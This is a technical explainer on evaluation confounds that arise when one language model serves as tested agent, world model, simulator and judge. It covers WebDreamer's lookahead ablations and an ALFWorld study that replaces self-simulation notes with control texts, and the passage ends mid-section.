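# Language models as both tested system and world model in one evaluation: separating the roles and reading the results

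## The roles a language model can play in an evaluation

A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers use such models to build agents, which take an action, such as clicking a button or calling a piece of software, read the result, and then act again. To evaluate an agent, developers give it a set of tasks and count how many it completes. Language models now also make up much of the test setup around the agent. A model may play the customer whom the agent serves, simulate the software that the agent operates, or grade the finished work. Often the same model fills each of these roles and is also the model under test.

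Several of these jobs involve predicting what an action will lead to, and anything that makes such predictions is a *world model*. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), defines a textual world model as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a text describing the next state. A language model can do this without special training. For example, it can be given a web page and the name of a button, then asked for the page that clicking the button would produce. An agent can consult a world model before it acts. Testers can also replace the real world with a world model and let the agent act on the text it produces. A good score means something different in these two cases, and it can be hard to interpret when the same model does the predicting, acting and grading.

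### An order to cancel

A hypothetical online shop wants to know whether an agent can handle its customer service. A customer has a pending order for a lamp (order 1042) and an order for a kettle that shipped this morning (order 1043). The shop cancels only pending orders. The customer asks the agent to cancel the lamp.

The *agent* is the tested system, the language model whose choices the shop wants to measure. It can look up an order, cancel one, or write back to the customer. The *environment* is everything that responds: the order database, the code that changes it, and the customer. After each action, the environment returns an *observation*, a line such as "order 1042 cancelled". The environment may also change in ways the observation doesn't show. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which may print nothing but makes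 a later attempt to read that file fail.

An agent can use *lookahead* to compare actions before taking one. It lists some candidates (cancel 1042, cancel 1043, ask for the order number), and a world model writes what the shop would probably return after each. A *scorer* then rates the candidates, and the agent carries out the one with the highest rating. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built lookahead into a web agent called WebDreamer, partly because some steps on a live site, such as submitting an order, cannot be undone.

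*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) gives a compact notation for the procedure. For each candidate $a_k$, the planner writes a *note* $n_k = L(h, a_k)$, where $h$ is the history so far. The scorer reads $h$, $a_k$ and $n_k$ and gives a rating $s_k$ between 1 and 9, and the agent executes the candidate with the highest rating. The notation is useful because it covers any text about the candidate, including predictions. When the agent's own model writes the prediction, the procedure is called *self-simulation*. All of this happens before the shop receives any instruction, and the real reply replaces the predicted one when it arrives.

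Now suppose the shop will not let an untested agent use its order system. The testers give a language model a description of the shop, the list of orders and the rules, and have it write the system's replies. The model is then a *simulator*, a world model that replaces the real environment during the test. When the agent cancels order 1042, the simulator writes "order 1042 cancelled", but no code runs and no database changes. Unless the simulator keeps track of that line, a later look-up may show the lamp as pending again. Nothing corrects a wrong prediction here, whereas in lookahead the real shop corrects it one step later. Long and colleagues explain that each predicted observation becomes part of the history on which the next action and the next prediction depend.

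A *user simulator* plays the human side of a conversation, and many tests combine one with real software. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests a retail agent much like the one in this shop. Its databases and tools are ordinary code, and a language model simulates only the customer.

An evaluation also needs a way to decide whether the agent succeeded. Yao and colleagues use fixed rules to compare the final database with the one correct outcome and to check that the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. When fixed rules can't check something the shop cares about, such as whether the agent explained the refund clearly, designers use a *judge*, a language model that grades the finished answer or transcript. The judge is easy to confuse with the scorer, but it is part of the test and runs after the agent's last action, while the scorer is part of the agent and runs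 before an action.

### One model in every role

A single model can technically fill all of these roles, because each role is a separate call with its own instructions and information. The simulator receives the list of orders, the agent has to request it, and only the judge receives the grading standard. *Role sharing* means using one model, or closely related models from one family, for more than one role in the same evaluation.

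*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) is an unusually complete case of one model filling several roles. An agent manages two simulated workers in Cairo who buy parts and assemble desk lamps. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol is the main agent. The same model also simulates the workers, the shops and the city, and a separate instance of it counts the lamps that meet a written standard. Ahmed and Khalil list the use of one model in all three roles among the limitations of their work.

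Using separate calls for each role keeps private information from passing between them, but the roles still share what the model learned in training, including its mistakes. Suppose the model has wrongly learned that a shop's customers can cancel a parcel in transit. If the customer asks about the kettle, the agent will try to cancel it, the world model will predict success, the simulator will grant the cancellation, and the judge will mark the task as solved. All four agree because they share the same mistake, which the shop's actual database would have exposed when the agent first tried to cancel.

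### What a confound is

A *confound* occurs when two causes change at once, so we can't tell from the result which one acted. For example, if a gardener gives a plant new fertiliser and moves it to a sunnier window on the same day, and the plant grows faster, nobody can say which change produced the growth.

Some made-up numbers show the same problem in the shop. Without lookahead the agent handles 60 of 100 orders correctly, and with it 70. Lookahead gave the scorer predictions. It also gave the scorer an extra paragraph about every candidate. So

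gain of 10 = effect of the predictions + effect of the extra text,

which is one equation with two unknowns. The split could be 10 and 0, or 0 and 10, or even −3 and 13, in which case the predictions did harm. Running the same 100 orders many more times would make the 10 more precise and would leave the split exactly as obscure as before. What helps is a run that changes one cause alone. If the scorer reads text of the same length that predicts nothing, and the agent now handles 68 orders, then about 8 of the 10 points come from the text and 2 from the predictions. Even this subtraction assumes that the two effects simply add up, which is a reason to choose the replacement text with care.

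Role sharing produces confounds of different kinds, depending on where the shared model sits.

### A world model inside the agent

In this arrangement, the agent plans with predictions, and its success is measured in the real environment. The score is therefore sound. If it counts 70 customers as having the right order cancelled, those orders were cancelled. The reason for the score is still in doubt, because an improvement from lookahead does not show that the model can predict what the shop will do.

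A simulation's note about a candidate action may help by restating a fact the model already had, rather than by predicting what will happen. For example, "the kettle has already shipped, so the shop will refuse" repeats a fact that the agent read ten messages earlier, and the model uses the fact once it is written next to the relevant candidate. Chen and Chen object that the usual comparison, with and without the simulation, removes the descriptive text together with the predicted state, so it cannot separate their effects. They propose holding the planner fixed and replacing only the note.

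The same confusion can also make a world model look worse than it is. Accurate predictions don't raise an agent's score if the scorer already ranks the candidate actions correctly without them, or if the right action isn't among the candidates. The unchanged score then looks like evidence of poor prediction. In *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out more generally that when a planner is tightly integrated, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the world model, the search over actions or the estimate of their value.

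### A world model as the test environment

When a simulator replaces the shop, the score may reflect the agent's ability to handle orders or how well the agent suits that particular simulator. A developer who reads "80 of 100 orders in simulation" as "80 of 100 orders in the shop" has assumed, without checking, that the score reflects ability.

Some simulator errors make the agent look better than it is. A language model may accept an order number in a format that the real software would reject, or play a customer who volunteers every detail and never changes their mind. If the agent and simulator are the same model, they may also share phrasing and assumptions, so requests that would confuse another system cause no problems.

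Other simulator errors penalize an agent that did everything right. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways in which such simulators fail: they invent plausible but false changes of state, contradict themselves within a single reply, and lose track of earlier changes. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to the shop example. An agent correctly processed a return, but the simulator refused it because it inferred from the dates that the return window had closed, even though the task included no such check. An invented rule like this lowers the score of every agent that meets it, including the one built on the simulator's own model. Holding both roles is therefore not automatically an advantage. If each model were tested only in a world it simulated itself, a model that simulates a strict shop would look worse than a weaker rival that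 simulates a lenient one.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the simulator is "part of the evaluation apparatus, not a neutral observer", and *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes user simulators in much the same way. A simulator's error is harder to allow for than a known, constant error because it can differ from one agent to the next.

### A model as judge of itself or a relative

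When a language model is the judge, the grade needs checking even if the environment is real and the transcript is accurate. Suppose the agent tells the customer "I have cancelled your order" but never calls the cancellation tool. A judge built on the same model may make the same mistake and accept the statement as true.

People misread such grades when they take a high grade as proof of quality, or a judge's preference for its own answers as proof of bias. The judge's own answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore objects to the common practice of measuring bias by subtracting the scores a judge gives to others from the scores it gives to itself, since the difference includes real quality as well as favouritism. A judge that adds a point to every answer is generous but does not show favouritism, because the ranking stays the same.

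*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-preference bias as a systematic tendency to favour *or disfavour* one's own output. For example, a model that marks down its own stock phrases would give lower scores to its own answers, even ones that an outside reader might have liked.

### Why developers share roles anyway

Often no other test environment is available. Hu and colleagues cite work such as emergency triage and nuclear reactor monitoring, where the systems are not open to the public and mistakes have irreversible consequences. Long and colleagues address cases where the original system is inaccessible but records of past interactions survive. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a language model writes an environment's replies without access to the real testbed.

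Building an environment is expensive, even where a developer could do it. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) instead describes each scenario in one readable file and has a language model simulate the environment from it. Ahmed and Khalil first wrote their city as a set of coded rules, but every round of checks turned up another corner case, such as a worker who kept searching a district after the agent had told him to stop, and the repairs sometimes broke something else. They switched to a language model, with 2,043 lines of Python for the few things that models do badly. Using language models as judges also saves money. Yang, Hu and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score the answers in their study, and estimated that human annotation would cost $5,000 to $7,500.

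Cost explains why language models fill these roles, but not why the same model fills more than one. That happens mostly because a team that needs a faithful simulator picks a very capable model, and a very capable model also belongs on the list of models to test. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter use Claude Opus 4.5 to simulate every scenario and also test it as an agent. They argue that this gives it no advantage, since all agents face the same simulation and the scenario file specifies what each action returns. Specifying the returns is a real safeguard. Using the same simulator for all agents is a weaker one, because that simulator can still suit one agent better than another.

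Using one model for both roles also has practical merits inside an agent. Li and colleagues note that a single model describes states consistently and avoids running a second system, while a separate predictor can serve many agents but may drift from the vocabulary or level of detail that a given agent expects. They do not assume in advance that either design is better. Sharing a model also does little harm in some checks. *BizAgentBench* (2026) used one model as both agent and customer to test whether the simulated customer followed the rules of the conversation. The agent's score did not matter because the check was of the customer.

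The right remedy depends on what the shared model is doing in the test:

| Arrangement | Question | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| World model inside the agent, real environment decides success | Did the predictions cause the gain, or would other text have done as much? | Keep the planner fixed and replace the predictions with control texts, true observations or another model's predictions |
| World model as the test environment | Does the score reflect ability, or fit with the simulator? | Run every agent with every simulator, and compare the simulators with the real environment or real people |
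| Model as judge of itself or a relative | Does the grade reflect quality, or the judge's tie to the author? | Compare the judge's grades with an independent measure of quality, for its own answers and for those of others |

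## Identifying what the usual test of planning by prediction measures

Developers usually test whether lookahead helps by running the same agent with and without it. The result can be hard to interpret, as WebDreamer shows. Gu and colleagues first posted it in November 2024. In its original form, one model did all the planning, and they added a further check to find out whether the simulation caused the gain.

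*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method in which a model plans using its own predictions. In this method, Reasoning via Planning, one model proposes steps, predicts the state after each step and helps rate the results, all inside a tree search. It solved puzzles such as restacking blocks entirely in text, whereas WebDreamer acts on websites and plans one action at a time.

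### How WebDreamer chooses an action

At each step the agent has an instruction from the user and a screenshot of the current page. It then goes through the following procedure:

1. A language model proposes candidate actions. The sampling method comes from Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, who collect 20 answers to the same prompt and keep the actions that occur most often.
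2. The model filters out candidates that are unlikely to help, which leaves $a_1, \dots, a_K$. If one action is clearly the best, the filter may leave only that one.
3. For each remaining candidate $a_k$, a world model writes $M$ predictions. Each is a short description of what would change on the page.
4. A scorer rates each prediction $J$ times. A rating $v_{k,m,j}$ is 1.0 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track, and 0 otherwise. The candidate's score is the average, $s_k = \frac{1}{MJ}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{J} v_{k,m,j}$.
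5. The agent executes the candidate with the highest $s_k$, takes a new screenshot and starts again. It stops when the model issues a stop action, when it reaches the step limit, or when it has repeated an action more than three times.

Suppose the agent in the lamp example makes two predictions per candidate and rates each prediction twice. "Cancel 1042" gets 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, which average 0.875. "Ask for the order number" gets 0.5 every time. "Cancel 1043" gets 0, 0, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.125. The agent cancels order 1042 because that candidate has the highest average.

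In the first version, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, proposed the actions, filtered them, predicted their outcomes and scored the predictions. In an April 2025 revision, Gu and colleagues also tried other world models for the predictions in step 3 but kept GPT-4o as the scorer. The agent carried out its chosen actions on working websites, not in a model's simulation of them.

### The gains and the check

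Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent, which picks its next action from the current page without lookahead. On VisualWebArena, a set of 233 tasks on three self-hosted websites, the success rate was 23.6% (55 tasks) for WebDreamer and 17.6% (41 tasks) for the reactive agent. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, the rates were 37.0% and 26.0%. An automatic grader that agrees with human judgment 85% of the time scored those 100 tasks. Current agents are far stronger than GPT-4o, so these rates are of historical interest, but the test method is still relevant because later lookahead agents rely on the same kind of evidence, as Chen and Chen point out.

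WebDreamer might do better simply because it reviews its candidate actions before choosing one. To test this, Gu and colleagues removed step 3 and had the scorer rate the actions alone, a procedure they call reranking. On the VisualWebArena shopping tasks, the reactive agent solved 21.1%, reranking 22.8% and the full system 29.8%. They concluded that simulation "plays a crucial role in the planning process".

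This answers the objection they raised, because reranking accounts for only 1.7 of the 8.7 points. But the counts are small: out of 114 tasks, the reactive agent completed 24, reranking 26 and the full system 34. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the 7.0-point gap between reranking and the full system is about 5.8 points. A task-by-task comparison would probably reduce that error, since both agents attempt the same tasks. Another table in the same paper gives the reactive agent 19.3% and the full system 26.3% on the shopping site, which is 22 and 30 tasks. More runs would not show what the 7.0 points consist of, just as they would not for the shop's made-up gain of 10.

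### What disappears along with the prediction

With lookahead, the scorer in the shop might receive this note about one candidate: "Cancel 1043. The shop will refuse, because the kettle shipped this morning, and the lamp order will still be pending." Without lookahead, it receives only "Cancel 1043". The note contains a prediction (the shop will refuse), a fact the agent has already seen in the order list (the kettle shipped), and a comparison of the outcome with the customer's request (the lamp order will still be pending). It also gives the scorer about twenty more words about this candidate. Reranking removes the whole note, so if the agent then cancels the wrong order more often, the missing reminder about the shipping could be the entire reason.

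Predictions about real pages are just as mixed. In an example from Gu and colleagues, GPT-4o predicted that clicking "Dosage" on a page about the drug Humira would load a section with recommended doses and perhaps some warnings, that the page's address would include terms related to dosage, and that the search bar might stay the same. Most of this follows from the word on the button. Spelling it out may still help the scorer, but that help does not depend on knowing how this website behaves.

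Removing the predictions also reduces the averaging, because WebDreamer averages over several predictions and several ratings of each, and only the ratings remain. Koh and colleagues tested the effect of averaging ratings in an agent that visits pages instead of predicting them. On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, it solved 28.5% with a single rating per page, 32.5% with the average of five, and 37.0% with the average of 20. The total rise of 8.5 points is larger than the gap between reranking and full WebDreamer. Their agent searches several steps deep, so the figure may not carry over to WebDreamer, but a fair reranking run would need as many ratings per candidate as the full system gets.

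The scorer's task also changes when the simulation is removed. Gu and colleagues instruct the scorer to decide whether the simulated steps end in a page that fulfils the user's request, and their instructions say that the predicted changes may not match the real site. When the scorer receives only an action, it has no resulting page to assess, so it has to judge whether the action is a good move.

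There is also a reason why the check might *understate* the value of prediction. Removing step 3 does not remove all the prediction from the agent. The filter's instructions tell the model to take each action and "imagine whether it could be relevant to the task". The scorer's instructions ask for its reasoning before the verdict, and a scorer that reasons about a bare action can predict the outcome for itself. Altogether,

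7.0 points = prediction + length + description + reminder + extra averaging + changed question.

The check measures only the total effect of the simulation step, so it supports the claim that the step helps this agent, but not the stronger claim that the agent benefits from knowing what the website will do.

*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a very similar comparison on another web agent, with a different result. On 200 tasks, the agent solved 18.0% without predictions and 17.5% with predictions from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that was only prompted. It solved 22.0% with predictions from a world model trained on interactions with the test websites. Extra text from a prompted model therefore gave no overall benefit here. The form of the text seems to matter too. When Chae and colleagues trained the world model to write out the entire next page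 instead of describing what changed, success fell to 14.5%, below the agent with no predictions. But a whole page is harder to predict correctly, so this comparison also changes two things at once, the form of the predictions and their likely accuracy.

### Changing the world model

The better evidence in the WebDreamer paper comes from runs that keep the simulation step and change the model that writes the predictions. Gu and colleagues tried Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2-VL-72B, a small and a large model from Alibaba, and trained the small one further to make a specialised world model, Dreamer-7B. The table gives the success rate in percent with each model's predictions. Mind2Web-Live is a set of 104 tasks on real websites.

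| Benchmark | No predictions (reactive agent) | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-VL-72B | Dreamer-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 17.6 | 17.2 | 21.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 26.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 37.0 |
| Mind2Web-Live | 20.2 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 24.0 | 25.0 |

With Qwen2-VL-7B as the world model, the agent still writes a description of every candidate and averages its ratings, yet on two of the three benchmarks it solves one task fewer than the reactive agent. So the procedure is not enough by itself to produce a gain. This is evidence against the idea that length or extra sampling explains the whole gain, but it is not conclusive, because misleading predictions could cancel out a benefit from the extra text. Also, on Online-Mind2Web, even this weak world model produces a gain of 5 points, compared with 11 for GPT-4o.

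Dreamer-7B scores 4.7, 4.0 and 4.8 points higher than the model it started from. To make its training data, Gu and colleagues had a program click around the web at random and recorded the page before and after each action. Qwen2-VL-72B described the change between the two screenshots, and Dreamer-7B learned to write that description from the first screenshot alone. This training could well have taught it what web pages do, but it also taught it a style, because the instructions for the descriptions asked for high-level, functional accounts without trivial details. Dreamer-7B's prediction for the "Dosage" button, for example, is a single sentence about dosage information. Gu and colleagues suggest that the additional details in GPT-4o's version may be noise for the agent. The higher scores could come from more accurate predictions, more concise ones, or both.

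A separate test of the world models does not settle this either. Gu and colleagues collected 141 situations in which they knew the right action and some wrong ones. A world model predicted each action's outcome, the usual scorer rated the predictions, and a situation counted as correct if the right action scored at least as high as every wrong one. GPT-4o and the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B both reached 80.85%, and Dreamer-7B reached 82.98%, a difference of three situations. Because ties count as correct, a world model whose predictions all scored 0.5 would get 100%. Gu and colleagues also report no run in which the scorer rated the actions without predictions, which would show how many situations it gets right on its own.

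### Looking further ahead

WebDreamer can also predict more than one step. After predicting a page, the model proposes an action on that page and predicts again, and the scorer rates the whole sequence. On the 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, success was 37% with a horizon of one step and 32% with a horizon of two or three, against 26% for the reactive agent. The decline is only five tasks, but Gu and colleagues examined what went wrong and give a plausible explanation. When the model proposes the next action inside a simulation, it tends to choose something that would advance the task, even if the predicted page offers no such option, so sequences that begin with different actions all look roughly right.

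In the shop example, a two-step simulation of "cancel 1043" might continue with "cancel 1042" and end with the lamp cancelled, as the customer asked. The useless first action would then score about as high as the correct one. The agent picks the candidate with the highest score, so adding the same amount to every $s_k$ doesn't change its choice, and a prediction helps only if it separates good candidates from bad ones. Longer horizons also require the model to both propose actions and predict their results within the simulation. Yang and colleagues tested language models as world models and found that combining such functions tends to make performance less stable and can partly hide the gap between stronger and weaker models.

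The drop at longer horizons makes it unlikely that more simulated text is always better. It does not explain why one step helps, because a one-step note could distinguish the candidates either by predicting their effects or merely by describing them.

### Explanations that a better test must separate

An agent may score higher with lookahead for one or more of the following reasons. Chen and Chen separate some of them by giving the scorer control texts instead of predictions.

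- The prediction tells the scorer something it did not know about what the action will do. Only this explanation requires a world model that is accurate about the outcome.
- The note adds text, and the model may rate candidates better after processing more text, whatever it is about.
- The note describes the candidate. A bare "click [1234]" becomes a sentence about what the button is for, which needs no forecast.
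- The note puts a known fact beside the action it bears on, so the scorer does not have to find it in a long history.
- The note expresses a preference the model already had. If the model favours an action, it may write a rosier outcome for it, and the scorer then counts the same opinion twice. This could help when ratings of bare actions are noisy.
- The agent averages over more samples for each candidate, which makes the scores steadier.
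- The scorer judges a described result instead of a proposed move, and it may simply be better at that.

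## Replacing the agent's own predictions with control texts

To separate several of these explanations, Chen and Chen changed only the scorer's notes in an agent that plays ALFWorld. ALFWorld is a text game in which the player does household chores by typing commands such as "open fridge 1". Objects start in random places and most are out of sight at first, so the player spends much of the game searching. An action's *executability* is whether it takes effect in the current state. When a command cannot take effect, the game replies "Nothing happens."

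ALFWorld is a poor stand-in for a website or a shop, but unlike them, it allows a search program to calculate the shortest way to finish a game from any position. Chen and Chen can therefore mark each choice right or wrong without waiting to see whether the agent succeeds.

### Grading a single choice

A search program played each of 274 games twice. After the first step, it made a random move a quarter of the time, so some positions contained a mistake to repair. Chen and Chen discarded 18 playthroughs in which the program took too long. They picked three positions from each of the others, which gave them 1,590 decisions.

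Every decision has four candidates: the search program's own move, two other moves that the game allows, and one move that the game allowed at another point in the same playthrough but that would fail now. This last move might be taking a mug from a shelf the agent has already left. A random pick is right about 26% of the time.

The test used three models: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba and Gemma-4-31B from Google. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. As in the original WebDreamer, the same model writes the notes and rates the candidates.

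WebDreamer averaged several sampled ratings, but a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so Chen and Chen could read off the probability of each digit from 1 to 9 and compute the expected rating:

$$s_k = \sum_{r=1}^{9} r \; p(r \mid h, a_k, n_k)$$

If the model assigns 60% probability to a rating of 7 and 40% to a rating of 8, the score is 7.4. The average of sampled ratings would approach the same value as the number of samples grew, so no condition can gain from extra sampling. This rules out one rival explanation for WebDreamer's result.

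To decide which choice is correct, the search program computes a cost for each action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q^*(s,a) = 1 + \text{length of the shortest plan from the state after } a$$

Suppose the agent must put a clean mug in the coffee machine and is standing in front of the mug. The shortest solution has five steps: take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine, put the mug in. Taking the mug leaves four steps, for a total of 5 including the action itself. Trying to clean the mug before picking it up does nothing, so all five steps remain and the total is 6. Walking to the sink empty-handed brings the total to 7, because the agent has to come back. A choice is correct if no other candidate has a lower total, and its *regret* is the number of extra steps compared with the best candidate.

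The search program has access to the location of every object, which the agent isn't given. An agent that sensibly looks for a mug in the cabinet can therefore be marked wrong because the mug happened to be in a drawer.

### The notes

The table shows what the scorer would read beside the candidate "open fridge 1" in a game about finding a lettuce. The wording of the examples is made up or shortened.

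| Note | Example for "open fridge 1" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | How well does the scorer do with bare actions? |
| Generic text | A neutral sentence about candidate actions, cut to the length of the self-simulation | Does more text help, whatever its content? |
| Intent | "Look for the lettuce in the fridge" | Does it help to describe the candidate without predicting a result? |
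| Recalled observation | What the agent last saw in the fridge, or a line stating that it has not been there | Does it help to repeat a known fact? |
| Self-simulation | "The fridge is open. In it you see a lettuce and an apple" | Does the agent's own prediction help? |
| Shuffled self-simulation | The prediction for one of the other three candidates | Does the note have to match its candidate? |
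| True next state | The game's real reply: the fridge is open and holds an egg and a lettuce | How much would a perfect one-step prediction help? |
| True dynamics | The real reply without the list of objects | How much of that help comes from knowing whether and how the action works? |
| Shuffled true state | The real reply to one of the other candidates | Does the scorer use what it reads? |
| Flipped outcome | "Nothing happens" if the action works, a success message if it fails | Does the scorer use the reported outcome? |

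The deliberately wrong notes make a null result easier to interpret. If self-simulation had no effect, the scorer might not be using its notes, in which case wrong notes would have no effect either.

One decision shows how a self-simulation can do harm. Llama-8B has to look at a CD under a desk lamp, and it is standing at garbage can 1, where it has just seen the CD. Without notes, the correct choice, taking the CD, scores 7.34, the highest of the four candidates. Going to garbage can 1, where the agent already is, scores 6.82. Llama-8B then predicts that this move will bring it to the garbage can and reveal the CD. With that prediction, the move's score rises to 7.47, so a useless move ranks above the correct one. With the game's true reply, "Nothing happens.", the move's score falls to 5.04.

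The prediction was right about the CD, and its only error was about whether the action could be executed. Repeating a known fact can therefore do harm, because the fact can appear next to an action that doesn't use it.

### Accuracy over 1,590 decisions

Without notes, Llama-8B chose correctly in 67.7% of decisions, and the two larger models each did so in 85.3%. The table shows the percentage-point change from these figures for each kind of note.

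| Note | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Intent | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Recalled observation | −3.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Self-simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Shuffled self-simulation | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| Flipped outcome | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| Shuffled true state | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
| True dynamics | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| True next state | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

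Self-simulation changes accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.1 points, and the 95% interval includes zero for all three models. The scorer does use the notes it is given, since wrong notes lower its accuracy by 5 to 12 points and true ones raise it by 8 to 11. Length has no effect here, and a description of the candidate adds at most 1.9 points.

Chen and Chen also tried a scorer that sees all four candidates at once and picks the best. The pattern of results was the same for Llama-8B and Qwen-27B. Gemma-31B scored only 63.6% in this format without notes. Self-simulation raised its accuracy to 69.2%, but the generic sentence, which contains no prediction, raised it to 70.3%. Without that control, an ordinary comparison with and without lookahead would have reported a gain of 5.6 points from prediction.

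The wording of the prediction also matters. When the models wrote a short description of what the action changes, a format closer to WebDreamer's prompt, Llama-8B gained 2.7 points and the two larger models lost about 3. A null result with one prompt does not rule out small positive or negative effects with another.

### Why the agent's own predictions add nothing at one choice

For Llama-8B, the explanation is that its predictions are wrong about which actions can be executed. Each of the 1,590 decisions includes one action that fails, and Llama-8B describes 86% of these actions as working. It makes the garbage-can mistake in all 209 cases where the failing action is a move to the agent's current location. Its scorer can't make up for these errors, because without notes it rates working actions above failing ones no more often than chance.

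Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B predict executability much better and describe only 25% and 27% of failing actions as working. But a warning can prevent few bad choices, because even without notes Qwen-27B picks the failing action in only 3.7% of decisions and Gemma-31B in 2.6%, compared with 20.7% for Llama-8B. With self-simulation, these shares are almost unchanged at 3.9%, 2.8% and 20.8%.

The larger models' warnings also tend to come where they are least useful. Without any note, Qwen-27B's scorer already ranks the failing action last in 58.7% of decisions. Qwen-27B's simulation predicts the failure in 83.6% of those decisions and in 62.3% of the others. Gemma-31B's figures are nearly the same. So the prediction and the rating draw largely on the same knowledge, as we should expect when one model writes both.

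Chen and Chen also found statistical support for this account by relating the correctness of each choice to the quality of the simulations behind it, controlling for whether the scorer was right without them. The share of candidates with correctly predicted executability strongly predicted a correct choice for all three models. The accuracy of the predicted objects was a weak predictor for Llama-8B and not a predictor for the other two. These are correlations, and predictions may be more accurate when the decision is easy. Interventions provide stronger evidence. Correcting only the executability of each simulation raised accuracy for every model, and giving Llama-8B predictions from Qwen-27B also raised its accuracy.

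Asking the model to check whether an action could be carried out did not replace that outside help. In one variant, the model first had to state whether the action's preconditions held, for example whether the agent was holding the object. The share of failing actions that it described as working fell to 32% for Llama-8B, 11% for Qwen-27B and 3% for Gemma-31B, but accuracy changed by −0.4, +1.3 and −0.2 points, respectively. Llama-8B overcorrected and predicted failure for a quarter of the actions that would have worked.

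### How much a better prediction could have added

The gain of 8 to 11 points from true observations overstates what a good world model could achieve. In 572 of the 1,590 decisions, the right move is to visit or open a place that the agent has not seen. The true observation then reveals objects in random locations, which a model could not predict exactly however much it knew about households. Qwen-27B gains 21.3 points on these decisions, which is about 122 of its roughly 134 extra correct choices overall.

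The true-dynamics note is a fairer standard because it contains only what an agent could have worked out. It adds 7.2 points for Llama-8B, which lacks this knowledge, and about 2.5 points for the larger models. The null result for Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B therefore means that self-simulation failed to achieve a gain of about 2.5 points rather than 8.

An earlier result on websites looks similar, because true outcomes were useful there too and models could barely predict them. Chae and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick the right action from ten. It succeeded 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% when it also saw the page each action would produce. In a separate test, GPT-4o and three other models had to tell the real next page from a similar but wrong one. They averaged 54.75%, where guessing gives 50%.

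### Whole games

An agent in use proposes its own actions and has to continue from their results, which tests of single choices don't capture. Chen and Chen therefore also ran Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B on 134 complete games of up to 40 steps each. They left out Llama-8B because it solved too few games in a pilot run. At each step, the agent samples eight actions and keeps the four most frequent distinct ones as candidates. The reactive agent takes its most likely action.

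In the table, "return visits" is the share of moves that go back to a place the agent has already visited.

| Note | Qwen-27B, games solved | Qwen-27B, mean steps | Qwen-27B, return visits | Gemma-31B, games solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 100 (74.6%) | 17.4 | 51% | 104 (77.6%) |
| None (reranking) | 109 (81.3%) | 17.3 | 39% | 95 (70.9%) |
| Intent | 116 (86.6%) | 15.8 | 31% | 99 (73.9%) |
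| Recalled observation | 117 (87.3%) | 14.7 | 29% | 97 (72.4%) |
| Self-simulation | 121 (90.3%) | 13.7 | 32% | 103 (76.9%) |
| Shuffled self-simulation | 102 (76.1%) | 20.8 | 40% | not run |
| True next state | 119 (88.8%) | 12.7 | 35% | 104 (77.6%) |

Qwen-27B solves 12 more games with self-simulation than with reranking (95% interval about 5 to 19). So this kind of note clearly helps over a game, though it didn't help with a single choice. It helps as much as the true next observation does. With a note containing only what the agent saw earlier, the model solves 8 more games than with reranking, and with a statement of intent it solves 7 more. These gains add up to 15, so they can't be separate shares of the 12.

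Chen and Chen conclude that a self-simulation mostly restates what the agent already knows or believes about a candidate. At a single choice, the scorer has already used that knowledge. Half of the 1,590 decisions come at step 3 or earlier, when there is little history to search. Later in a game, the words "go to shelf 4" alone don't indicate whether shelf 4 was empty last time. The note adds that information at the point where the scorer uses it.

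In one game, Qwen-27B has to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it visits shelves 1 to 12 in order, opens two cabinets and the safe, then visits all the shelves again and fails. With self-simulation, it first imagines a watch on the armchair and another on the dresser. It tries the armchair, the sofa, a side table, one shelf and four cabinets, then finds a watch in a drawer and finishes in 16 steps. The armchair had no watch, and the agent never went to the dresser, which did have one. The predictions helped by sending the agent to plausible places and away from the shelves.

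### Problems with the explanation

The watch game also shows a weakness in the account. Every prompt in the experiment contains the task, the opening description and at most the last ten steps. When the agent went back to shelf 1, its first visit was at least fifteen steps in the past, so the scorer could not have found it in the prompt. If the recalled observations cover the whole game, they act as a memory aid by adding information the prompt no longer contains, rather than restating what is there. Self-simulation cannot do this, because the model writes it from the same prompt.

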